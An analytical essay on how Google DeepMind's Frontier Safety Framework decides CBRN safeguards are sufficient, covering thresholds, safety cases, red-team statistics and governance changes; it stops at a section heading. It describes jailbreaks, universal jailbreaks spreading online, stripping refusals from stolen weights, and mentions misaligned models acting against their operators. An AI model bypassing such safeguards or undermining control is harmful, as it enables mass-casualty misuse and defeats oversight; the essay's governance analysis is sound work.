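# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Decides That Safeguards Are Sufficient

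## What the Framework is and how it works

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote for its most advanced models. It covers how the company tests a model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what protections it will add once a model has them. The rules began as a voluntary commitment, but laws in the European Union and California have since imposed duties relating to such documents.

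Several AI companies publish similar documents, generally called frontier safety frameworks or policies ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying such models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023. The commitments are usually conditional. If a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections ready before going further. This approach suited 2023, when developers could not reliably predict what a larger model would be able to do and their existing models mostly lacked the abilities that worried them. It let them avoid both halting development, at great expense, over a danger that might be years away and having to write the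 rules in the middle of a product launch once the danger appeared.

Anthropic piloted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, counts Google DeepMind as the third. Governments were also encouraging companies to adopt such policies. The British government published a guide to safety processes before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. Google DeepMind released version 1.0 the week before the Seoul summit and planned to discuss it there, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported.

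Google DeepMind's own employees drafted the *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose rules would constrain the company's releases, as is normal for documents of this type. The acknowledgements in the original 2024 version credit eight developers, including Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, working under leaders who included the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Four of the eight also worked on version 2.0. An internal Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work, according to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The acknowledgements also thank METR for its expertise, and a footnote cites earlier documents from METR, the British government, Anthropic and OpenAI.

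### From threat model to response plan

The process starts with threat modeling, in which staff work out the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to contribute to that harm. This minimum is called a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. It describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a model that reaches a CCL may still be safe enough to release, but releasing it requires a justification that a weaker model would not need.

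The example used throughout is the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies' frameworks are converging on this domain, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google co-founded. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

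In this definition, "uplift" is the difference the model makes to an attacker, and a footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the CCL even when a rival's model already offers the same help. "Expected" harm is harm weighted by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises its yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths then rise from one a year to ten, so the additional expected harm is nine deaths a year. The definition gives no figure for "severe", so it is impossible to tell whether nine would count.

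A precise figure for harm would be hard to defend. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, Google DeepMind said it built its CBRN scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgment. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical data was lacking, and used them mainly to prioritize scenarios.

The definition has also changed. Version 1.0 covered only biology, and a model met its lower threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) widened the domain to all four weapon types and set the threshold at substantially increasing a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3.1 instead uses expected harm, which also depends on how likely anyone is to try and to succeed. Expected harm is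 closer to what people care about, but it is harder to measure.

To find out how far a model is from a CCL, Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations, which test for the dangerous ability itself. For CBRN uplift, a test might pose the technical problems that an untrained attacker would get stuck on. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a determined user would give it, because a model tested without them can look weaker than the systems people will build from it. Even a good test doesn't fully show what a model would do in the real world. In version 2.0, the company called its CCLs conservative and admitted that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm.

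Because the tests happen at intervals, a model could be well below a CCL in one round and reach it before the next. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold somewhat below the CCL. In version 1.0, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure combining model size, data, computing power and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also aimed to design the tests so that a model would pass them before coming within that same distance of the CCL.

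Version 3.1 has no such numbers. The company does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have gained abilities that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The alert threshold may be based on expert opinion as well as test scores.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but it may also consist of moving the alert threshold if Google DeepMind judges that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant. Moving the threshold can be reasonable, because models can get top scores on an easy test long before they are dangerous, and an alert that is always triggered is useless. However, it means that the people responsible for responding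 to an alert can also change the threshold that triggers it.

The framework's plan for safeguards that are not ready in time has changed between versions. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests, to keep a model from reaching a CCL without safeguards in place. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 does not mention a hold. It lists conditions under which the company will consider further development or deployment acceptable, and readers have to infer that a model that fails them must wait.

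Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* distinguishes a TCL, which is a level of danger with its own assessment and safeguards, from an alert threshold, which only indicates that a CCL may be near. The CBRN TCL has nearly the same wording as the CCL, with "significant" in place of "severe", and the GovAI reviewer reasonably complains that the document doesn't explain the boundary between the two.

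### Two kinds of mitigation

A response plan has two kinds of safeguards. The first, deployment mitigations, applies to a model in use. For a model at CBRN uplift level 1, these would include training it to refuse requests for help with weapons, monitoring conversations for such requests, closing the accounts of people who keep trying, and finding and patching "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. The company might also verify users' identities, so that a vaccine researcher could get answers that unverified users could not.

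Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. These measures include limiting which employees can access the weights and hardening the software they use to do so. Google DeepMind grades security on a scale borrowed from the research institute RAND. Since version 3.1, the mitigations have aimed to prevent unauthorized changes to the weights as well as theft.

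Deployment mitigations cannot replace security mitigations, because most of them work only while the developer is running the model. Google monitors conversations and closes accounts on its own servers, but a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where Google can do neither. Refusal training remains in the copied weights, but further training can remove it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The developer also cannot patch or recall a stolen copy. Even the strongest refusal training and monitoring in the industry would therefore offer little protection if the weights were easy to steal, or if a company chose to publish them.

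Deployment and security mitigations also apply at different times. For misuse risks such as CBRN, version 3.1 requires adequate deployment mitigations only before external release, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. It requires adequate security for further development as well, because someone could steal the weights before the model is released.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish that refusals, monitoring and account bans together keep malicious actors from using a CBRN-capable model. Since version 2.0 of the Framework, Google DeepMind has therefore used safety cases to assess deployment mitigations. It defines a safety case as an assessable argument that the severe risks tied to a model's CCLs have been reduced to an acceptable level.

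Safety cases are much older than AI. British nuclear operators must justify the safety of their plants to a regulator in writing, and parts of aviation, including air traffic control, work in a similar way. The offshore oil industry adopted the practice after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and Britain made this law in 1992. The point in each industry was to move the burden of proof onto the operator. The operator has to explain why its particular plant is safe, and critics can challenge that explanation, whereas completing a checklist would fulfill the operator's duty even if the checklist missed something.

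A safety case usually has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. For the CBRN example, the main claim might be that releasing the model to the public adds no more than an acceptable amount of expected harm. One supporting claim might be that the model refuses dangerous requests, with test results as evidence. Another might be that getting around the refusals takes so long that monitoring catches anyone who tries, with evidence from testers paid to try. This structure lets a reviewer see where the argument is weakest. If the testers were less skilled than real attackers, the second supporting claim fails, and the main claim may fail with it. Someone still has to decide, outside the safety case, how much expected harm is acceptable.

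In version 3.1, the safety case supplements a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An internal Google body, which the document calls "the appropriate governance function", decides whether that risk is acceptable.

### The four versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website:

- **Version 1.0 (May 17, 2024)** set CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and graded both deployment and security mitigations by level.
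- **Version 2.0 (February 4, 2025)** replaced the deployment levels with the review of a safety case, recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, and made a first approach to models that deliberately undermine human control.
- **Version 3.0 (September 22, 2025)** added a CCL for harmful manipulation and, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained, extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research.
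- **Version 3.1 (April 17, 2026)** introduced TCLs, raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs, and merged misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its operators' intentions) with machine learning research.

Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 in a short note added to the announcement of version 3.0, and some coverage came late. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), written for the online advertising trade, reported the changes as news that September and described version 3.1 as still the newest. Version 3.1 was evidently in use the following month, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against CCLs and TCLs separately.

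### When is a safeguard good enough?

All four versions depend on a judgment that some set of safeguards is sufficient, but there is no standard way to make that judgment. METR (2025) noted in an earlier edition of its survey that the field had no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A developer could set a numerical limit in advance, such as a maximum rate at which skilled testers can get weapons advice out of the model, and delay the release until the model meets it. A limit on risk itself would be more direct, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that such limits are difficult to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. A developer could instead fix a procedure and a decision-maker, so that safeguards are sufficient when a designated body has read the safety case and decides that they are. Or it could compare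 its model with those of other developers, and reason that a release adds little danger if equally capable models are already available with weaker protection.

These tests can give different results for the same model. A CBRN-capable model might miss its target for resisting jailbreaks but still win an internal council's approval and seem cautious compared with a competitor's model. Google DeepMind has used all of these tests since 2024, in different combinations for deployment and for security. Does any of them commit the company to an answer before it knows which model it wants to release?

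## The 2024 version: a robustness target set before deployment

Google DeepMind came close to such a commitment in version 1.0, in one row of a table that sorted deployment mitigations into four levels. The levels let staff match the strength of the safeguards to the danger of the capability. Dragan and colleagues explained that the company did not want the strongest safeguards everywhere because these might slow innovation and put useful abilities out of many people's reach.

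| Level | Safeguards | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Safety training and filters against general misuse | Nothing specific to a dangerous capability |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The usual industry safeguards, aimed at the specific capability | Periodic red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker |
| 2: Safety case with red team validation | Similar to Level 1, plus some protection against misuse inside the company | Proof before deployment that the safeguards meet a "robustness target" |
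| 3: Prevention of access | Measures that give high confidence that nobody can use the capability at all | None yet, because the technical options were an open research problem |

Levels 1 and 2 called for much the same safeguards but differed in what the company had to prove, and when. At Level 1, it could release the model and check from time to time whether the safeguards were adequate, whereas at Level 2 it had to prove they were adequate before release.

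### How Level 2 would have worked

Under Level 2, Google DeepMind aimed to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". Staff would first use a safety case that covered the model's capabilities and planned deployment to set the robustness target, a standard for how well the safeguards had to withstand attack. Then they would apply the safeguards and have a red team attack them. The company would deploy the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target.

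A model at version 1.0's lower biology threshold would presumably need a stricter target if it were a chatbot open to anyone than if it were offered to a few vetted laboratories, because many more people would try to misuse it.

The order of these steps matters because staff can easily loosen a standard once they have the results. Suppose the red team gets through about once in 6,000 attempts. If the company had set its target at 1 in 10,000, the safeguards have failed, and staff must either improve them or openly change the target. Without a target, staff with a launch date approaching could find reasons to call the same result adequate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends, for much the same reason, that developers register their target rates and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. A target set in advance can still be too lax, and Google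 DeepMind left itself free to choose the number.

### What it would take to meet a target

Google DeepMind never published a target, so the figures here are illustrative. If people make 10,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and the company will accept an average of at most one success a year, the safeguards can fail in no more than 1 attempt in 10,000.

To test this, the red team makes many attempts and hopes that none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The company wants n to be large enough that, if p were 1 in 10,000 or higher, all n attempts would fail at most 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n of roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 attempts, and Kaur's exact figure is 29,956.

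If one of the attempts succeeds, the number needed for the same confidence rises to about 47,000. The target, "below a prespecified amount", could refer to either the average number of successes a year or the number in any given year. At a success rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the average is one success a year, but there is a 26% chance of two or more in any given year. A company that wanted to be 95% sure of having at most one success in a year would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000, and about 84,000 tests without a success to show it.

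Public test sets are far smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520, so a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 attempts, ten times the limit in the illustration, would still have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure.

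Still, a test of 30,000 prompts is feasible, since a computer can generate and send them. Kaur uses 100,000 as an example of a practical upper limit. If the size of the test were the only difficulty, Google DeepMind could have met a target like this.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The harder problem is that the rule of three assumes the attempts are independent. The rule is standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, describes how drug developers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. It works well there because one patient's reaction to a drug generally doesn't affect another's, but attackers learn from their own failures and from each other's successes.

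Even automated tests are less independent than they look, because many of their prompts tend to come from the same few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the test set counts as only about 29% of its nominal size. The 30,000 prompts in the illustration would then amount to fewer than 9,000, enough to support a limit of roughly 1 in 2,900.

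The number of independent attempts shrinks much further when the testers are skilled humans. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, Kaur counts them as one attempt because they belong to a single campaign. A second attempt would mean starting again with a different person or a new random seed. Taken literally, the illustrative target would require 30,000 such campaigns, which is hardly practical with human experts, even though their attacks matter most for a weapons capability.

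The attempts are not independent after release either. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a "universal jailbreak", a simple way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Someone who finds one can post it online, where others can use it. In the illustration, the first 4,000 attempts of the year might all fail, and then most of the remaining 6,000 succeed. A success rate measured before release would stop being accurate after the first few months.

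Real attackers may also try harder than the testers did. To make up for this, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, recommends giving red teams advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This makes the test more demanding, but it also makes it harder to estimate incidents per year from the result.

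### Other ways to set a target in advance

None of this rules out a target, but it suggests that a success rate per attempt is the wrong quantity to measure. One alternative is to count whole campaigns and measure how well they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a campaign would break through weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall ninefold, and after a second independent failure they have fallen 81-fold. A developer would need thousands of fixed prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. But this method requires knowing both rates. To measure the rate for weak safeguards, a developer has to run the same campaign on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

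Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, instead measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They describe a hypothetical developer that first sets a threshold for expected harm, for example in deaths per year. Its red team then records how many hours it takes to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, adding time for every account ban. Experts estimate how long amateurs would be willing to spend on an attack, how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, how many would try each year and how much damage a successful attack would do. Time spent getting past the safeguards leaves attackers less time for the attack itself, which lowers their chance of success. The developer multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtracts the risk that would exist without the model,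 and releases the model only if the result is below the threshold.

The testing continues after release, and the developer has a month to fix a problem before the risk crosses the threshold. To check that a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because an amateur still needs a long time to carry out an attack. The same approach would fail for attacks that take only days.

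This is recognizably the Level 2 procedure with a better unit of measurement, so it was at least possible to design a target in advance. It is less clear whether anyone should trust the resulting number. Clymer and colleagues still assume that each attempt is independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think developers can choose cautious figures. They also describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A company that wanted to release an AI system could probably defend estimates on either side of the threshold.

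### What Google DeepMind left open

Version 1.0 did not address these difficulties. Google DeepMind published no number, did not define an incident, and did not say over what period it would count incidents. It called the mitigation options in the table "illustrative" and said that it would need to tailor them, because some dangerous abilities are closely tied to useful ones and some misuse is hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

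More importantly, version 1.0 did not say which mitigation level each CCL required, and Google DeepMind left that matching to future work. The number in a CCL's name, such as "Bio amateur enablement level 1", was unrelated to the numbering of the mitigation levels, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique from the week of the release. Google DeepMind could have assigned every CCL to Level 1 without contradicting its own text, so nothing in version 1.0 guaranteed that any model would ever have to meet a robustness target.

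Stein-Perlman also observed that the company often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and argued that the plan was too imprecise to commit to anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed, though he was glad that a plan existed at all. He wrote in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), from the team behind the framework, largely accepted the criticism in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They agreed that the framework made no commitments, explaining that the science was young and best practices would have to change. They wrote that getting the work done mattered most in the end, and pointed to the dangerous capability tests they had run on Gemini 1.5. That is a fair answer for capability testing, but it doesn't help much with safeguards, where the work included choosing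 a target. They listed matching CCLs to mitigations as a high priority for future versions.

### Why the target disappeared

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the deployment levels with a safety case review and dropped the prespecified amount and the robustness target.

The company explained in a footnote that it had derived the new process from Level 2, which it thought was worth applying to all CCLs and which "extends naturally" to the risks that would have required Level 3. In its public announcement, it described the new process as more rigorous. Shah and Farquhar (2026) later wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that version 2.0 substantially strengthened the Framework and made it much clearer what mitigations the company would expect at each level of danger.

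They have a point, because under version 1.0 a model with a dangerous capability might have needed only Level 1 safeguards, with no proof before release. Version 2.0 ruled this out for general releases by requiring a safety case for every misuse CCL. It is also hard to say that the company gave up a working safeguard, because it had aimed to implement version 1.0 by early 2025 and replaced it that February. The company also considered the risks that version 1.0 covered to be beyond the models of the time.

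But in the footnote, Google DeepMind explains only why it extended the process, not why it removed the target. The company could have required a safety case for every CCL and also set a target for each one. The mention of Level 3 suggests a possible reason. If a capability is so dangerous that nobody should ever get access to it, the acceptable failure rate may be something like one in a million, and confirming that would take about three million clean tests. A process that has to cover such capabilities can't always depend on a statistical demonstration. But Google DeepMind did not make this argument, and the argument would not justify dropping the target for capabilities where Level 2 would have been enough.

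A likelier explanation is that nobody knew how to do the measurement well, though the company has not given this as the reason. Two months after version 2.0, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described as "underdeveloped" the methods for turning stress tests into a number that clearly settles whether to deploy. It predicted that early safety cases would rely heavily on qualitative evidence. This assessment seems right given the trouble with independence, and a precise target that no test could verify would have created unjustified confidence in the safeguards.

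Even so, Google DeepMind could have kept the part of Level 2 that did not depend on precise measurement. Version 2.0 could have required a target in hours of expert effort, or a written statement from the reviewers, before they saw the results, of what would persuade them, but it requires neither. Staff revise the safeguards and the safety case together until they are ready to submit them, and the reviewers then decide whether the case is "adequate".

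## How a safety case is prepared, reviewed and approved

The procedure that replaced the robustness target has had the same outline since version 2.0, but Google DeepMind has changed which releases need approval, what reviewers must judge, and what happens when the safeguards are not ready.

### Developing the safeguards and the argument together

The procedure starts when a model reaches a CCL or, since version 3.1, a TCL. In the CBRN example, staff begin with the threat scenarios and the results of the capability tests. They build safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring, have testers attack them, and use the results to improve both the safeguards and the safety case. They repeat this as many times as needed before giving the safety case to the reviewers.

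In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said little about what a safety case should cover beyond the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Version 3.0 has a longer list of factors, which version 3.1 largely repeats. It includes how well the safeguards work, how likely attackers are to bypass them, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, how widely the company will offer it, what other companies' models can do, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse. The list is optional, since the assessment "could" take such factors into account. Staff could leave out an inconvenient factor without breaking any rule in the text, though a good reviewer would presumably ask about it.

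Writing the safety case while developing the safeguards makes it easier to correct weaknesses. If testers find that the monitoring misses requests in less common languages, staff can fix the monitoring and test again, whereas a team that wrote its argument at the end might be tempted to explain the gap away. The drawback is that safeguards tuned against one set of attacks may do badly against new ones.

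The usual remedy is a final test by people whose attacks the developers have not seen. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind called for "assurance evaluations". Its reports on Gemini models use this term for tests that a group outside the development team runs on held-out material. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has referred instead to automated evaluations and red teaming, without saying who should conduct them or whether any attacks must be new.

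### What a misuse safety case contains

For version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind drew on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which ties each safety case to a given operational context. The context matters because an argument that holds for one release can fail for another. For example, a case for offering a CBRN-capable model to ten vetted laboratories might depend on the developer knowing every user, so it would not help justify a public app.

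The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of misuse safety case. In an inability case, staff use capability tests to argue that the model cannot provide dangerous help. In the other kind, they accept that the model could provide such help and use red-team results to argue that the safeguards will stop attackers from getting it. A model that has reached a CCL has the dangerous ability by definition, so staff must make the second kind of case.

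The Framework has no template for such an argument. For the CBRN example, it would probably need claims like these:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat scenarios include the main ways to misuse the model | Case studies and expert surveys | A plausible route to a weapon that no scenario includes |
| The safeguards respond to the dangerous requests in those scenarios | Tests with a wide range of requests | Innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to dangerous help |
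| Getting past the safeguards takes more skill or time than most attackers have | Red-teaming | Testers who were less skilled or patient than real attackers |
| The company can find and fix a new jailbreak before anyone completes an attack | Past response times and simulations | An attack that takes less time than the fix |
| Nobody can run the model without its safeguards | Security tests | Theft or publication of the weights |

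The main claim holds only if all five supporting claims hold. A model that refuses every dangerous request in the tests could still be unsafe if the threat scenarios left out an important one. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind evaluates the second and third claims under separate headings, "coverage" and "adversarial robustness". The safety case procedure doesn't cover the last claim, because the Framework has separate rules for security. A safety case for deployment therefore has to assume that the weights are secure.

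Researchers disagree about how well AI developers have adapted safety cases from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the AI literature's understanding of what safety cases are for, and works through a CBRN example using established safety engineering methods. According to Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, engineers in safety-critical industries typically assess the risk, set targets for reducing it and derive safety requirements from those targets. They can then use the safety case to show that they identified and met the requirements. Version 1.0 of the framework had a similar step in its robustness target for Deployment Level 2. Without such a step, developers have to argue that the risk is low enough with no published requirement to measure it against.

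### Which deployments need approval

Google DeepMind has widened the set of deployments that need approval, most of all in version 3.0.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that trigger review | Misuse CCLs, then including machine learning research | CCLs for misuse and machine learning research | The same CCLs, plus TCLs |
| External releases covered | General availability | All | All |
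| Internal uses covered | None | Large-scale use of models at a machine learning research CCL | High-risk use of models at a machine learning research or misalignment threshold |
| What reviewers assess | Safety case | Safety case | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case at a CCL |

"General availability" meant a public release for production use without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. Under version 2.0, the company could therefore have given a CBRN-capable model to thousands of selected customers before any body had approved the safety case. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and limited who could use it. If a model released this way had reached a CCL, versions 3.0 and 3.1 would have required approval, but version 2.0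 would not.

Internal use needs approval only for models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control. Flynn and colleagues explained that developers are likely to build such models into their own work, where a misaligned model could cause harm without any outside attacker. The requirement first depended on the scale of the internal deployment. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind made it depend on the use instead, and listed building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research as examples of high-risk uses. For example, five engineers would now need approval to let a model rewrite Google's access controls, despite the small deployment. The new criterion fits the danger better, but the review can happen only if someone recognizes that the use is high-risk.

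For misuse thresholds such as CBRN, employees can use a model internally without this review. In version 3.1 the company says that background checks, access restrictions and other baseline controls are enough for now to deal with the risk of insider misuse.

A footnote in version 3.1 allows the company to skip the capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. These releases still need approval, for which the governance function must find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. Assuming that it has is a reasonable substitute for an assessment, because outside testers may be the people who discover what the model can do, but this works only if the release is small and private.

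### The change to residual risk assessments

In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the safety case was the main document, and the reviewers decided whether it was adequate. In version 3.1, the main document is the residual risk assessment. A model at a TCL needs only this assessment, while a model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

In the CBRN example, a model capable of contributing to "significant" harm now needs approval before external release, even if it falls short of the CCL. Version 3.0 did not require this approval. The change therefore brought more models under review, but the less dangerous ones need a less demanding argument. The weakness is that staff must classify the model first, and the boundary between the two levels is unclear. If they place a borderline model at the TCL, nobody has to write a safety case for it.

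Reviewers also used to judge the argument in the safety case, but now they judge the risk itself, with the argument as part of the evidence. These judgments can differ, because a well-argued safety case can show that the risk is high, and the risk can be low even if the argument has a gap. Judging the risk directly is sensible, but it may give reviewers more room to approve a release whose safety case they find unconvincing. Version 3.1 does not make clear whether they could do so. It says that their decision on residual risk includes a safety case where the model has reached a CCL, but does not say that the safety case must be adequate in its own right.

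### Who decides

Google DeepMind has never named the body that approves safety cases, which version 2.0 called "the appropriate corporate governance body". The company named three councils that might approve response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the Framework. The company did not say that these councils would review safety cases too, though it would be natural for them to do so.

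In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, one of its founders, led the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the framework list King as one of the leaders of the work and Legg and Ibrahim as contributors. All three know the rules well, but they are also senior figures in the company that wants to release the model.

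Version 3.0 no longer names the councils and leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". It also drops version 2.0's requirement that a council approve the response plan for any model that crossed an alert threshold, even if staff thought the model was still below the CCL. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, apart from the rule for low-risk releases, the only release approvals that the company describes are for models that have reached a threshold. If staff conclude that a model has reached no threshold, the Framework treats its risk as acceptable, and no governance function has to confirm their conclusion. This conclusion is in effect an inability case, and it may be the most consequential judgment in the process because it determines whether the remaining steps happen.

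Version 3.1 has a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind says that it has assigned responsibilities at all levels of the organization and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, objects that this does not tell readers who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google (2026) is similarly general in an update on its responsible AI work, which says that experts review AI launches to confirm that they meet the company's standards.

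Being vague is practical because companies reorganize. A framework that named a council would be out of date as soon as the company merged it with another. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Google was reorganizing related work, moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models.

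*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, says Google is moving its AI risk assessment team, whose work includes testing models for CBRN risks, out of DeepMind. King, who leads the team, responded that its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

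None of this shows that the team approves safety cases, since it may only supply evidence to the people who do. But version 3.1 does not make clear whether the move affected the governance function. Even without naming a committee, a framework can specify how senior its members must be, whether product managers may sit on it, and whether it can overrule the chief executive.

### Updates after release

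A safety case can become wrong after release, for instance when someone publishes a new jailbreak. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it "will" update the safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models, and that it might update the safeguards too. Since version 3.0, it has said it "may" update both in response to what it learns from monitoring the model in use. Version 3.1 adds that this includes information about incidents.

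The newer wording makes updating a safety case optional, but it requires any "material" update to go back to the governance function. Version 2.0 did not say who would review a revised case. Staff presumably decide what counts as material.

Google DeepMind sets no deadline for any of these steps, and it does not say whether the model must be restricted or withdrawn while the reviewers reconsider. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer has a one-month deadline. Google DeepMind could include a similar deadline in an individual safety case, but the Framework does not require it.

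### When the safeguards are not ready

Google DeepMind's wording on halting work has weakened. In version 1.0 of the framework, it wrote that it "would put on hold" further work or add protocols, but in version 2.0 it wrote only that the response plan "may involve" a hold.

Version 3.0 contains no sentence about putting development on hold, and version 3.1 did not restore one. Under the framework, the company can still refuse a deployment. In version 3.0, the company said the process would let it "reliably prevent" models with unacceptable risk from being deployed, and in version 3.1 it deleted the word "reliably".

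Google DeepMind did not explain that deletion, and the new wording may simply be more realistic about what an untested process can achieve. In the same revision, version 3.1, the company also closed a loophole by removing the words "for example". Version 3.0 had introduced its conditions for accepting the risk of a model at a CCL with "if, for example", so the conditions were only illustrations.

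Losing the hold matters little for a model whose only dangerous ability is CBRN uplift, because a ban on external release would prevent most of the harm that a pause would, as long as the weights are secure.

The argument is weaker for models that can speed up AI research, because the danger begins inside the company. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind needs approval to use such a model to automate research, but it can train the model further without showing that its deployment safeguards are adequate. Further training could make the model more capable before anyone knows how to control it in its current form. The Framework's only explicit condition on this training is adequate security. Security protects against theft and tampering, but does little when the company's own developers are making the model more dangerous. The company could still decide to stop training, but version 3.1 doesn't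 specify when it would.

### Internal and outside review

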